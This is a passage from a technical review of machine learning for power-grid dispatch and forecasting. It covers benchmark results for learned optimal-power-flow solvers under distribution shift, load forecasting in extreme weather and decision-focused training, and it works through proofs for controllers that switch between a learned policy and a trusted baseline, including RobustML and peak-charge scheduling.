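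The three test grids have 30, 118 and 300 buses. For each grid, Liu and colleagues randomly varied demand with a standard deviation of 12%, solved every case conventionally and kept only those with a solution. They trained on 10,000 cases, used 1,000 for tuning and tested on another 1,000.

Prediction error is the average difference between the predicted and optimal generator output, relative to the optimal output. Line overload is measured on the worst line in each test case and averaged over the cases. The cost gap is the difference in cost between the learned dispatch and the conventional solution.

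In these normal conditions, the standard network's prediction error on the 118-bus grid was 0.711% for DC and 0.306% for AC. Dispatches with small errors could still be unusable. On the 300-bus DC grid, linear regression came within 0.003% of the optimal cost but still broke limits. Moving output between two generators with similar costs barely changes the total cost, but it sends power down different lines.

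Violations also grew with the size of the grid. The standard network's were close to zero on 30 buses and largest on 300.

### Wider variation and heavy congestion

Liu and colleagues then took the models trained on the 118-bus grid and tested them, without retraining, under two shifts in conditions. The first raised the standard deviation of demand from 12% to 25% and kept the same operating limits. The second used a standard test case with much heavier loading, congested lines and different operating limits.

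Under the wider variation, the median increase across methods and three measures (prediction error, total violations and cost gap) was about threefold in DC and twofold in AC. Prediction error roughly doubled for most DC methods. Under congestion, the standard network's error rose to 78.020% in DC and 87.063% in AC. The graph network did worse still in AC, where the resulting power flows could not be calculated in any test case.

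The table shows six of the DC methods on the 118-bus grid. An overload of 100% means that the line carries twice its rating.

| DC method | Error, normal | Error, wider variation | Error, congested | Worst line overload, congested | Cost gap, congested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1.0% | 2.1% | 79% | 146% | −28.9% |
| Standard network | 0.7% | 1.5% | 78% | 146% | −29.2% |
| Network trained with penalties | 0.4% | 0.8% | 66% | 212% | −30.3% |
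| Network trained on optimality conditions | 0.8% | 2.2% | 69% | 169% | −30.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2% | 2.1% | 51% | 76% | −28.9% |
| Prediction plus projection | 0.4% | 1.0% | 13% | 0% | +3.8% |

Five of these methods have cost gaps of almost −30%. A gap can be negative because the optimum is the cheapest dispatch that respects the limits, and a dispatch that violates them can cost less. Suppose a town needs 100 MW. A distant plant can supply power at $20 per MWh over a line rated at 50 MW, and a local plant charges $60. The cheapest feasible dispatch takes 50 MW from each and costs $4,000 an hour. If a learned solver takes all 100 MW from the distant plant, its dispatch costs $2,000 an hour, a gap of −50%, but the line carries twice its rating.

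In the benchmark, the standard network sets the output of every generator except one, which supplies whatever is missing, even if it is far too small. In the congested DC test, that generator ended up about 1,800 MW outside its permitted range on average. The benchmark still calculated the cost of this impossible output from the generator's ordinary cost curve. Such a dispatch satisfies any upper limit on generation cost, even one equal to the optimal cost.

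### Why penalties in training did not help

Five of the networks were trained with physical limits or optimality conditions in their objective. Under congestion, they violated limits about as badly as the standard network, and in the DC tests all five had a slightly larger total violation.

A training penalty discourages a network from breaking limits on the training examples, but nothing checks its output after training. These networks also take only the demand as input, so they could not adjust when the congested test changed the limits. The DC graph network does receive the generators' limits, but not the line ratings, and it failed too.

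Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely learned correlations in the training data rather than the physics of power flow. The congested test supports this only in part, because it changed demand and limits together, and even a model that had learned the old grid perfectly would have failed when the limits changed. The test with wider variation kept the limits fixed, so it better measures how well the models handle unfamiliar demand. In that test, performance degraded moderately.

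When Liu and colleagues increased the number of training examples on the 118-bus grid from 1,000 to 35,000, the standard network's AC prediction error fell from 1.29% to 0.22%, but its reactive-power violations fell by less than half. All of the examples came from normal conditions, so the experiment doesn't show whether more data would help under congestion.

### What correction costs in computing time

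Only projection and recovery kept violations low under congestion. Both received the new limits and enforced them on each case, so their success is weak evidence about the networks that supplied the first guess.

Projection took 7.4 milliseconds per case, compared with under half a millisecond for the standard network. The conventional DC solver took about 420 milliseconds on the same grid in the benchmark's reference timings. Projection's dispatches cost 3.8% more than the optimum because it chose the feasible dispatch nearest to a bad prediction, which is usually not the cheapest one.

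Recovery reproduced the optimum because it discards a failed prediction and solves the whole AC problem. It took about 600 milliseconds under congestion, compared with 13 for the standard network. The reference time for solving the AC problem without a network was 433 milliseconds. Every test case failed the check and triggered the solver, even in normal conditions, so the learned prediction saved no time on the 118-bus grid.

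On the 300-bus grid, recovery saved time in normal conditions, taking 1.6 seconds against 14.1 for the conventional solver. But it failed in 108 of the 1,000 test cases and returned the uncorrected prediction. All 108 had a feasible dispatch, because Liu and colleagues had removed any cases without one, so the failures came from the recovery solver. A correction step therefore needs its own fallback for when its solver fails.

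### Forecasting demand in extreme weather

Tests of forecasters are closer to what grid operators do today than tests of learned solvers. Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, trained models on hourly Texas demand and weather from 2018 to 2022, tuned them on 2023 and tested them on 2024 and 2025. Their main model averages the forecasts of two neural networks. Its average error was 1.18% over the two test years and roughly doubled, to 2.07%, on 142 events with unusually high or low demand. The error of an LSTM, an older type of network, also roughly doubled, from 2.20% to 4.30%.

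Knowledge of physics did help here. Demand in Texas follows a U-shaped curve as temperature rises, because people use more power in cold and hot weather. Abubakkar and colleagues penalised forecasts that strayed too far from that curve or that changed implausibly fast from one hour to the next. The two penalties together cut the typical error on the extreme events from 1,861 to 1,587 MW. The curve presumably changed less between training and testing than the operating limits did in the OPF benchmark.

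The models had a 2% error on an easier task than ERCOT faced in December 2022, when it underestimated demand by 8%. ERCOT was forecasting a day ahead, while these models forecast only the next hour from the last 24 hours of demand and measured weather. They didn't need weather forecasts, which were a main source of PJM's errors during Winter Storm Fern. Their training data also included Winter Storm Uri, so they had already learned from a more severe winter emergency.

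Extreme days are rare, so a model may have only a few similar examples to learn from. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, tried few-shot adaptation, which adjusts a forecast using a handful of past examples without retraining the model. Their model compares the coming day with a sample of past days and gives the most similar ones more weight. They tested it on days whose demand curves differed sharply from those of the surrounding two weeks, using eight years of PJM data and New England data from 1985 to 1992.

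Hu and colleagues report a 22% reduction in squared error against the strongest alternative, but in their results table the error falls only from 0.99 to 0.95 on the PJM data (about 4%) and from 0.11 to 0.10 on the New England data (about 9%). The PJM difference is smaller than the spread they report for each model. They compared models only on extreme days, so their results don't show how much worse any model did than on ordinary days.

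### Policies that act over time

When a learned policy controls a battery or a fleet of charging cars, its errors change the conditions it faces next. If it empties the battery too early in an unfamiliar heatwave, it must meet the evening peak with no stored energy, a situation that may be even further from its training data. Single-step tests such as ML-OPF-Bench cannot measure this effect.

*SustainGym* (Yeh, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides five simulated tasks for testing reinforcement learning, from charging electric vehicles to scheduling data-centre jobs when electricity is cleaner. The tasks include realistic distribution shifts and cases with several learned controllers acting at once. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms left significant room for improvement on these tasks.

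SustainGym developers Christianson and Yeh later worked on the protected controller for the four-turbine plant, and Yize Chen, another SustainGym developer, worked on ML-OPF-Bench. Newer benchmark suites include *PowerZooJax* (2026), which covers power systems and is built on JAX, a library for fast numerical computing.

Reinforcement learning can perform badly even without a distribution shift. On the 30-bus DC grid in normal conditions, the policy that Liu and colleagues trained had a prediction error of 80% and a cost gap of −24.5%. It reached that low cost by overloading the worst line by an average of 33%. The reward penalised overloads but averaged them over all 41 lines, so one badly overloaded line probably reduced the reward very little. On the 118-bus grid, the same method had a prediction error of only 1.2%.

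### When a less accurate forecast gives a better dispatch

Xu and colleagues tested decision-focused training, the cost-based approach they favour, on a 14-bus grid with four solar plants. A first dispatch uses a solar forecast, and a second adjusts the generators once the actual solar output is known.

A solar forecaster trained for accuracy had an average error of 6.89%, and the grid using it had an average hourly cost of £491.52. With a forecaster trained on cost, the error was 22.68% but the hourly cost was only £474.21. With a perfect forecast the cost was £456.36, so the less accurate forecaster removed about half of the avoidable cost. It tended to predict too little solar power, which saved money because in this system finding extra power at the last minute costs more than having too much.

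Xu and colleagues then made demand uncertain as well, setting it in the second stage to the most expensive value within a fixed range. The worst-case cost of the dispatch based on a perfect solar forecast could then exceed that of the dispatch based on the decision-trained forecast. With a perfect solar forecast, the first stage schedules just enough generation for the expected demand, so any extra demand needs expensive last-minute power. The decision-trained forecast is pessimistic about solar output, which leaves some generation to spare. The forecaster trained for accuracy had the highest worst-case cost of all. A version trained against the uncertain demand had a lower worst-case cost than the decision-trained forecaster, and its cost in normal conditions was only slightly higher.

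This finding also limits the usual theoretical account of a bad forecast. The definitions of consistency and smoothness in Section 1 assume that zero forecast error is the best case. That is correct when the forecast covers everything uncertain, but it may not be when the forecast is perfect for one quantity and another is still unknown.

Decision-focused training has lowered costs on more than one grid. In *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026), it cut dispatch cost by 2.82% on a small test grid, although its forecasts scored 18.5% worse on a standard accuracy measure. A separate experiment on the same grid improved that score by 12% but changed the average cost by less than 0.1%.

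Decision-focused training has its own weakness under distribution shift, because the forecaster adapts to one particular optimiser. When Xu and colleagues added a grid-stability limit to the dispatch, the saving over the accuracy-trained forecaster fell from 3.5% to about 2%. Retraining with the new limit raised it to 2.6%. An operator who changes its reserve rules or loses a large plant might therefore have to retrain the forecaster, even in normal weather. The training data and the scored hours also came from the same year, so the tests don't show how the saving would hold up in different weather.

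A lower cost can also come with more unserved demand. *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (2026) compares the effects of demand and solar forecast errors on a microgrid with a battery. Demand errors alone raised the cost by 3.39% over that of a perfect forecast, and solar errors alone raised it by 1.12%. But the solar errors left 3.595 kWh of demand unserved, about 28 times the 0.126 kWh left by the demand errors. The amounts are small, but ranking the two cases by cost would put them in the wrong order for anyone who mainly cares about reliable supply.

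### How closely the tests resemble real conditions

Controlled tests can show that a particular failure is possible and what caused it, but not how often it will happen, because the researchers choose the distribution shift. A 78% error under congestion is strong evidence against using that network without a check, but it does not predict the average error on a real grid.

The wider-variation test is milder than it sounds. Liu and colleagues added random noise to demand at 99 points on the 118-bus grid. If the noise at each point is independent, most of it cancels out, and a standard deviation of 25% at each point becomes only about 3% for total demand. Cold weather raises demand nearly everywhere at once, as Winter Storm Uri did in Texas.

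The congested test is harsher but in one way less realistic, because a real operator usually knows when a line's rating has changed and would pass the new limit to its optimiser. The test better matches an operator that has replaced the optimiser with a network and then loses a line. Liu and colleagues have left line and generator failures for future work.

The benchmark also keeps only cases with a feasible solution, so it excludes shortages like the one in the Southeast during Winter Storm Elliott. It has no ramp limits or batteries, so it can't show the effect of a forecast that is wrong in the same direction for days.

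The forecasting tests use real weather and demand, so their shifts are realistic, but they include only past extremes. The Texas test identifies extreme events by unusual demand, so a day like the Tuesday of Winter Storm Fern, when PJM's forecast was too high, might not count.

The large failures in the OPF benchmark would be easy to catch. On the 118-bus grid, a computer can calculate the power flows from a dispatch in about ten milliseconds, so an operator could detect an overload of 146% before any generator moves. The operator would then need a replacement dispatch.

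## Proofs for switching between a learned policy and a trusted baseline

When a learned policy's dispatch fails a check, a trusted baseline can supply the replacement. Overloads are easy to check for, but a policy can stay within every operating limit and still repeatedly waste money. The controller therefore needs a rule for when to switch to the baseline and when to switch back. Switching to the baseline late wastes fuel, and switching back and forth adds ramp cost. Researchers have proved upper bounds on total cost for several such rules. These bounds hold for every sequence of demand and every mistake the policy could make, as long as the model's assumptions hold.

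### Scheduling a microgrid without forecasts

*Online Energy Generation Scheduling for Microgrids with Intermittent Energy Sources and Co-Generation* (Lu, Tu and colleagues, 2012) presents CHASE, an early algorithm that needs neither a learned policy nor a forecast. It schedules a microgrid that can run its own gas or diesel generators or buy power from the main grid at a changing price. Starting a generator can cost as much as running it at full output for several hours, so a start pays off only if net load or the grid price stays high for long enough, much as buying skis pays off only in a long season. CHASE uses the demand and prices so far to track what the offline optimum would do.

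Let q be the cost of local power at full output, divided by the highest possible cost of getting the same power and heat from outside. CHASE never costs more than the smaller of 3 − 2q and 1/q times the offline optimum. This limit is 2 when q is 1/2 and 2.5 when q is 1/4, and it never exceeds 3. Lu and colleagues also proved that no deterministic algorithm, meaning one that makes no random choices, can guarantee a lower limit.

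On real demand and wind data, CHASE performed far better than the limit. It cut costs by 17%, while the offline optimum would have cut them by 22%, so its bill was about 6% above the optimum. But CHASE was not designed to use a learned policy that is usually good and occasionally terrible. Lu and colleagues improve the guarantee with a short look-ahead window, but their proof assumes the forecasts in that window are correct.

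### Switching costs and the doubling method

Theorists study dispatch as a case of online optimisation with switching costs. The switching cost replaces the ramp term in Section 1's dispatch formula, and for a power plant it is the sum of its generators' ramp costs. When the running costs are convex, meaning that a blend of two decisions never costs more than the same blend of their costs, theorists call the problem convex function chasing.

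Guarantees without advice get weaker as the number of generators grows. With d outputs to choose, the best known algorithm for convex costs can cost d + 1 times the offline optimum. When switching costs are measured by straight-line distance, no algorithm can guarantee a cost below about √d times the optimum, or ten times for 100 generators. This is one reason to measure a protected controller against an existing baseline.

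Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues (2020), in *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions*, gave the first general way to combine a policy with a baseline. Their method, adapted from work in the 1990s, alternates between the two controllers and doubles the cost limit at each switch. It follows the policy until the policy's own total cost passes $1, then the baseline until the baseline's own total passes $2, then the policy until its total passes $4, and so on.

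The method never costs more than nine times as much as the cheaper controller. Suppose it is now following the policy on a $16 budget. Its earlier budgets of $1, $2, $4 and $8 total $15, and switching between controllers cost at most another $15, so the overhead is at most $30. The method abandoned the policy earlier, when the policy's total cost passed $4, so the overhead is at most 7.5 times the policy's cost. This bound approaches 8 as the budgets grow. Adding the policy's own cost brings the total to at most 9 times the policy's cost.

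A guarantee that allows nine times the cost of a good policy is of little use for dispatch, since MPC with a correct forecast saved about 5% compared with greedy control in the microgrid. Christianson, Handina and Wierman (2022), in *Chasing Convex Bodies and Functions with Black-Box Advice*, reduced the factor to just above 3 by giving the two controllers uneven budgets. They also proved that, in their setting, a rule that always copies one controller or the other cannot guarantee less than three times the policy's cost and still limit the damage from a bad policy.

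Their model lets the two controllers' decisions move arbitrarily far apart, and its guarantee allows no fixed extra amount. Real generators have a minimum and maximum output, so any two plans stay within a known distance of each other. RobustML, which Christianson and colleagues developed for the four-turbine plant, uses this limit.

### How RobustML decides when to switch

Let D be the maximum cost of ramping from the policy's decision to the baseline's at any one time. The operator chooses two trust parameters, ε and δ. Smaller values keep RobustML closer to the policy.

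RobustML keeps two running cost totals, one for the policy and one for the baseline. Each total is what that controller would have spent, including ramp cost, if it had run the plant alone from the start. At every step, RobustML computes both controllers' decisions, adds the cost of each to that controller's total, and then chooses between the two controllers.

- If it is following the policy, it switches to the baseline only when two conditions hold. The policy must have run up a cost of at least 2D/ε since the last time RobustML left it, or since the start. The baseline's total must also be less than δ times the policy's total.
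- If it is following the baseline, it stays there for as long as the baseline's total is less than δ times the policy's. Once that stops being true, it returns to the policy.

The threshold 2D/ε prevents frequent switching. Leaving the policy and coming back adds at most 2D in ramp cost, so RobustML waits until the policy's cost reaches 2D/ε, when 2D is at most a fraction ε of that cost. The δ test checks that the baseline has been cheaper by a wide enough margin.

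### A seven-hour run

The isolated microgrid from the worked example, with the same fuel and ramp costs, shows how the tests work. Suppose the generator must run between 60 and 100 kW. Two plans can then differ by at most 40 kW, so at $0.15 per kW of ramping, D is $6. Let ε be 0.5 and δ be 0.8. The threshold 2D/ε is then $24.

Net load is 100 kW in hour 1, falls to 60 kW in hours 2 to 6, and returns to 100 kW in hour 7. The policy wrongly forecasts clouds all day and holds the generator at 100 kW, which costs $20 an hour. The baseline is greedy control, which follows net load.

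| Hour | Net load | Policy's total | Baseline's total | Baseline ÷ policy | RobustML follows | RobustML's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 kW | $20 | $20 | 1.00 | policy | $20 |
| 2 | 60 kW | $40 | $38 | 0.95 | policy | $40 |
| 3 | 60 kW | $60 | $50 | 0.83 | policy | $60 |
| 4 | 60 kW | $80 | $62 | 0.78 | baseline | $78 |
| 5 | 60 kW | $100 | $74 | 0.74 | baseline | $90 |
| 6 | 60 kW | $120 | $86 | 0.72 | baseline | $102 |
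| 7 | 100 kW | $140 | $112 | 0.80 | policy | $128 |

The policy's cost passes $24 in hour 2, but the baseline's total does not fall below 0.8 of the policy's until hour 4. RobustML then ramps down and pays $12 for fuel and $6 for the ramp. In hour 7 the baseline has to ramp back up, which brings its total to exactly 0.8 of the policy's. Since this is no longer below δ = 0.8, RobustML returns to the policy.

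RobustML costs $12 less than the policy and $16 more than the baseline. The extra $16 is the fuel it wasted in hours 2 and 3, before the evidence against the policy was strong enough.

### The theorem and its proof

Christianson and colleagues proved that RobustML's cost is at most the smaller of

(1 + ε + δ) × the policy's cost

and

(1 + (1 + ε)/δ) × the baseline's cost + (1 + 2/ε) × D.

In the seven-hour run, the limit based on the policy is 2.3 × $140 = $322. The limit based on the baseline is 2.875 × $112 + $30 = $352. RobustML spent $128.

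**The limit based on the policy.** RobustML's bill has three parts.

1. While it follows the policy, it pays what the policy pays. Over the whole run this is at most the policy's total cost.
2. Each switch adds at most D. Ramping from the policy's last output to the baseline's next output costs no more than going by way of the baseline's last output. That detour consists of a jump between the two controllers, which costs at most D, and a ramp that the baseline's own total already includes. Leaving and returning therefore adds at most 2D. The policy must spend at least 2D/ε before each departure, and RobustML never counts the same spending twice, so all the switches together add at most ε times the policy's cost.
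3. While it follows the baseline, it pays what the baseline pays. It stays only while the baseline's total is below δ times the policy's, so this part is at most δ times the policy's cost.

Adding the three parts gives 1 + ε + δ. In the seven-hour run they were $80, $12 and $36.

**The limit based on the baseline.** Suppose first that RobustML is following the policy when the run ends, and consider the last time it returned to the policy. It returned because the baseline's total had reached at least δ times the policy's, so the policy's total was at most 1/δ times the baseline's. RobustML's own total at that moment was at most 1 + ε + δ times the policy's, and therefore at most (1 + ε + δ)/δ = 1 + (1 + ε)/δ times the baseline's.

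RobustML then stayed with the policy until the end for one of two reasons. Either the policy had spent less than 2D/ε since then, which adds less than that amount to the total cost, or the baseline's total was still at least δ times the policy's at the end, in which case the same calculation covers the whole run with no added term.

If RobustML is following the baseline when the run ends, this limit applies up to the point where it last left the policy. After that, it incurs one more switching cost of at most D, and then the baseline's own costs. The bound is therefore a multiple of the baseline's cost plus 2D/ε + D, as in the theorem.

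The proof has a small gap at the first step. In the pseudocode in *Robustifying machine-learned algorithms for efficient grid operation* (Christianson, Yeh and colleagues, 2022 workshop version), RobustML adopts the policy's first decision without testing it. If that decision were expensive enough, RobustML's cost would exceed the limit based on the baseline. Running the test from the first step closes the gap and leaves the rest of the proof unchanged.

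### Choosing ε and δ

The table gives the guarantee when ε and δ are equal. The last column shows how much the policy's cost must exceed the baseline's before RobustML switches away from the policy.

| ε = δ | Limit as a multiple of the policy's cost | Limit as a multiple of the baseline's cost | Multiple of D added to the baseline limit | Policy's total ÷ baseline's total needed to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
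| 0.1 | 1.2 | 12 | 21 | more than 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 6 | more than 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.43 | 3.86 | more than 1.43 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | more than 1 |

The last column shows that small values of δ give little protection. At δ = 0.1, RobustML would keep using a policy that costs nine times as much as the baseline indefinitely. This fits the power-plant simulation, where RobustML stayed too close to a failing policy at the smaller settings. δ must be 1 before RobustML will leave a policy simply because it costs more than the baseline. At that setting, the theorem allows a cost of up to three times the policy's, the same factor as the earlier switching methods, but its limit relative to the baseline is much lower than theirs.

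ε and δ need not be equal. If an operator will pay up to 1.4 times the policy's cost, they must add up to 0.4. Setting both to 0.2 limits the cost to 7 times the baseline's plus 11D. Setting ε to 0.02 and δ to 0.38 lowers the multiple to about 3.7 but raises the added constant to 101D. For the microgrid, 101D is $606. That is more than a day's fuel but trivial over a year, so an operator judging the controller by its annual bill should choose a small ε.

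The fixed amount matters much more over short periods. Suppose that D is $5,000 for a larger plant that spends $25,000 an hour. With ε at 0.1, the policy must spend $100,000, or four hours' worth, before RobustML can switch away from it. Readers should therefore check guarantees for such added constants, which Zhao and colleagues state explicitly in theirs.

### Demand and cost must be known before each decision

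The theorem assumes that the controller knows the current demand and running cost exactly before it acts, and that only later steps are uncertain. Antoniadis and colleagues point out that this one-step look-ahead lets such algorithms handle unlimited costs. RobustML can calculate that the policy's next decision would be extremely costly and avoid it.

A sudden failure within the step breaks this assumption. Suppose the microgrid's generator is at 60 kW under a clear sky, and clouds cover the panels ten minutes after the hourly decision, leaving 40 kW of demand unserved for the remaining fifty minutes. Neither running total included the cost of that when RobustML chose. The same is true if a generator trips. The running totals would include the loss at the next step, but the theorem does not limit its size.

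Real dispatch departs from the assumption even when nothing fails. CAISO issues instructions for the next five-minute interval, so it has to forecast the demand they must meet. Over five minutes the forecast error is normally small, and reserve can cover it. RobustML's plant and the microgrid use longer steps, which leave more time for conditions to change.

### Decisions must not change future conditions

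RobustML tracks the total cost each controller would have incurred if it had run alone. The proof requires these totals to be accurate, so it assumes that today's dispatch does not affect tomorrow's demand, costs or limits. Zhao and colleagues observe that theorems about learning-augmented algorithms usually leave out this kind of feedback.

The assumption is reasonable for one plant in a large market. It is harder to defend for a company whose output affects the price, or for a controller whose customers change their demand in response to its prices. In those cases nobody can observe what the other controller would have paid, because its decisions would have led to different prices or demand.

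Storage creates a different difficulty, because RobustML can't return to the policy's plan at once if the policy would have kept a battery full and the baseline has emptied it. Antoniadis and colleagues note that methods like theirs can extend to new problems as long as the controller can simulate both algorithms and limit the cost of moving between them. A connected microgrid might meet that condition by buying the missing energy, although charging takes time. An isolated microgrid may have no way to get the energy. The same difficulty arises with a strict generator ramp limit, which the theorem doesn't cover.

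### The decision space must be bounded

D has to be finite, and the operator has to know it, because it sets the switching threshold. This is the easiest assumption to meet for generators because each unit has a minimum and a maximum output, and D is the difference between them times the ramp cost.

But D grows with the size of the fleet. If one RobustML controller manages ten identical plants, each with its own policy and baseline, D is ten times as large as for one plant. Running costs also grow about tenfold, so the fixed amount stays the same in proportion. RobustML would take a long time to react, though, if the fleet included large units with high ramp costs but low running costs, because D would then be large compared with the policy's spending.

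### The baseline may do badly too

The theorem holds for any baseline, so an operator can keep its existing method as the fallback. But if that method were hour-by-hour dispatch, which left so much demand unserved on the Irish benchmark, RobustML's limit would be a multiple of a cost that already included those shortfalls.

Greedy control has its own guarantee when running costs rise steeply enough. If moving away from the cheapest output adds at least s dollars of running cost for each dollar of ramp cost, greedy control costs at most 2/s times the offline optimum when s is below 2, and exactly the optimum when s is 2 or more. This holds because the optimum can avoid ramping only by staying away from the cheapest output, which raises its fuel cost.

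In the microgrid, each unneeded kilowatt wastes $0.20 of fuel an hour and would cost $0.15 to remove by ramping down, so s is 4/3. The greedy controller is therefore guaranteed to cost at most 1.5 times the optimum. With ε and δ both at 1, RobustML costs at most 4.5 times the optimum plus $18. If ramping cost $2 per kW instead, s would be 0.1 and the greedy guarantee would weaken to 20 times the optimum. The turbine plant has nonconvex costs, and nobody has published its value of s.

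The theorem gives the smaller of two limits, which helps only if the policy and the baseline don't fail together. A greedy baseline uses no forecast of later hours, so a bad forecast can't make both fail. If the baseline is instead MPC using the same weather forecast as the policy, the operator loses that protection whenever the forecast is wrong.

### Blending two decisions

When running costs are convex, a controller can average the policy's and the baseline's decisions instead of choosing one. If the policy calls for running a microgrid's generator at 100 kW and the baseline calls for 60 kW, the controller can run it at 80 kW, and the fuel cost will be at most the average of the two. Christianson, Handina and Wierman used convexity in this way to get below the factor of three that limits switching.

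At each step, their method for bounded problems, BdInterp, blends the policy's and baseline's decisions in the same proportions as in the previous step, then moves towards the baseline by an amount proportional to the policy's latest cost. If the baseline's total cost is no longer small compared with the policy's, BdInterp switches to the policy's decision. Its cost stays within 1 + ε times the policy's, for any ε the operator chooses. Their other method, Interp, doesn't need a limit on how far apart the two controllers can be, but it can't guarantee a cost below about 1.41 times the policy's when switching costs follow straight-line distance.

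RobustML only switches, yet its proved limit is tighter than BdInterp's. Suppose both methods must stay within 1.4 times the policy's cost, and costs are measured in units that make the baseline's total at least 1. BdInterp's limit, with its internal parameters set equal, is (14 + 11D) times the baseline's cost. RobustML's limit, with ε and δ at 0.2, is 7 times the baseline's cost, plus 11D. Because these are only upper limits, a blend could still do better on a typical day.

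Blending also fails when costs are nonconvex. Suppose the policy would run one turbine at full output with another switched off, and the baseline would do the reverse. An equal blend would run both at half output, which may be inefficient or below their minimum. Rutten, Christianson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions* that any reasonable algorithm for nonconvex costs must therefore switch. RobustML was meant for a plant with nonconvex costs.

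### Random choices

A controller that switches at random can do much better on average over a long run. Antoniadis and colleagues also gave a method that chooses between the policy and the baseline with probabilities that shift towards the cheaper one. Its expected cost is at most 1 + ε times that of the cheaper controller, plus a fixed multiple of D/ε. Over a year this added amount hardly matters, so the method's average cost would be close to that of the cheaper controller. RobustML can't guarantee this. When it has to stay within 1.2 times the policy's cost, with ε and δ equal, it is only guaranteed to stay within 12 times the baseline's cost.

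The guarantee covers only the average over the controller's random choices, so one unlucky run can cost more than the bound. The fixed amount also applies when the controller is compared with the policy, so the guarantee is weak for a single day. Christianson and colleagues chose a deterministic method for RobustML because they wanted guarantees that hold with certainty.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

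Part of the trade-off in RobustML's table is unavoidable. Rutten and colleagues proved a lower limit for the simplest case, a single output with convex running costs, such as one generator. For any ε below one half, a controller that costs at most 1 + ε times the optimum when its advice is perfect must sometimes cost at least 1/(2ε) times the optimum when the advice is bad. If the operator allows 10% above the optimum with perfect advice, the worst case is at least 5 times the optimum. Their algorithm for this case guarantees at most 231 times the optimum, so the true limit could be anywhere between 5 and 231.

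Nonconvex costs make the trade-off much worse. Rutten and colleagues showed that the worst case for a deterministic controller grows exponentially as ε shrinks. If running costs rise too slowly away from their minimum, the worst case has no limit. For example, a controller can stay within 1.5 times the optimum and have a finite worst case when s, the steepness used above for greedy control, is 0.5, but not when s is 0.2.

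These limits apply to guarantees stated as a pure multiple of the optimum. RobustML avoids them because its guarantee is relative to a baseline and adds a fixed multiple of D. If the two controllers could be arbitrarily far apart, the added term would be infinite and the guarantee would not limit anything.

RobustML also has to keep track of past costs, which it does with running totals. Rutten and colleagues studied controllers that use only their last decision, the current advice and the current cost function, and that behave the same way when the problem is rescaled or rotated. If such a controller has any finite worst-case guarantee, its cost can't stay close to that of good advice when running costs are not steep. At a steepness of 0.01, it may cost roughly 3.5 times as much as perfect advice.

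Christianson, Shen and Wierman (2023), in *Optimal robustness-consistency tradeoffs for learning-augmented metrical task systems*, studied controllers that may choose at random in an unbounded decision space. Their algorithm, DART, sets the probability of following the policy based on the policy's cost so far and the distance between the policy and the baseline. Its average cost is at most 1 + ε times the policy's, but its bound relative to the baseline's cost grows exponentially in 1/ε. They proved that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in general, even with convex costs.

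The proof for convex costs uses a switching cost that adds up the changes in each output, weighted differently for each. Ramp costs for a fleet of different generators have exactly this form, which brings the result closer to dispatch. But the proof needs decisions that can be extremely far apart, which real generators don't allow. When D is bounded, DART's bound relative to the baseline is only a multiple of 1/ε, plus a multiple of D/ε.

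*The Price of Near-Perfect Consistency in Online Metric Matching with Predictions* (Ali, 2026) works out how fast the exponential grows when an algorithm that follows the advice is combined with a reliable one, and the guarantee may not include any amount that depends on D. Under general assumptions about the cost of moving between the two, the smallest possible factor against the reliable algorithm is about e^(2/ε), ignoring smaller factors. That is about 55 when ε is 0.5 and about 485 million when ε is 0.1. RobustML can also stay within 1.1 times the policy's cost, by setting ε and δ to 0.05, and its cost is then at most 22 times the baseline's plus 41D. The smaller factor is possible because each generator's output has a known limit.

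## Proofs for buying energy when prices and peaks are uncertain

RobustML can undo a bad decision by paying the ramp cost of moving back to the other plan, but a large electricity customer can't undo a high peak. Besides an energy charge for every kilowatt-hour, its bill usually includes a peak charge (also called a demand charge) for the highest draw in any interval of the billing month. Suppose a factory pays $15 per kW of peak demand and draws at most 1,000 kW all month, except for five minutes at 1,400 kW. The extra energy costs about $3, but the peak charge rises by $6,000, and nothing the factory does in the rest of the month will lower it.

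Peak charges make up 20% to 80% of the energy bills of Google's data centres, according to *Online Peak-Aware Energy Scheduling with Untrusted Advice* (Lee, Maghakian and colleagues, 2021). RobustML's proof doesn't cover these charges, because it allows only for costs that depend on the current output and the one before it, whereas a peak charge depends on every draw since the month began.

### Grid power or a local generator

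Lee and colleagues consider a site that can buy from the grid or run its own generator. The generator costs more per kilowatt-hour but adds nothing to the peak. In the basic version, the site needs either nothing or one fixed amount of power in each interval, and the generator can supply all of it and change output instantly.

With hindsight, the best plan uses only one source all month. The first interval of grid power incurs the whole peak charge, and after that the grid is always cheaper. Let p_g be the generator's cost per unit of energy, p(t) the grid price, e(t) the demand in interval t and p_m the peak charge. The break-even number is

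σ = (1/p_m) · Σ (p_g − p(t)) · e(t)

The sum is the extra cost of running the generator all month. If σ is above 1, that cost exceeds the peak charge, so the site should use the grid. Otherwise it should use the generator.

The site can't know σ until the month ends. An earlier algorithm without advice therefore starts on the generator, keeps a running total of the extra cost, and switches permanently to the grid when the total reaches p_m. This is ski rental again, with the generator's extra cost as the rent and the peak charge as the purchase price. The algorithm costs at most 2 − β times the optimum, where β is the lowest grid price divided by the generator's cost.

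Lee and colleagues add a forecast of σ and a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust. The site now switches when the extra cost reaches s · p_m. If the forecast of σ is above 1, s is λ, so the site switches early. Otherwise s is 1/λ, so it switches late. The rule's consistency is 1 + λ(1 − β) and its robustness is 1 + (1 − β)/λ, both measured against the optimum.

Suppose a site needs 100 kW whenever a machine runs. The generator costs $40 an hour, the grid costs $20 an hour and the peak charge is $1,000, so β is 0.5 and the two sources break even at 50 hours of use.

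| λ | Switch to the grid if the forecast is above 50 hours | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | after 50 hours | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | after 25 hours | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0.25 | after 12.5 hours | 1.125 | 3 |

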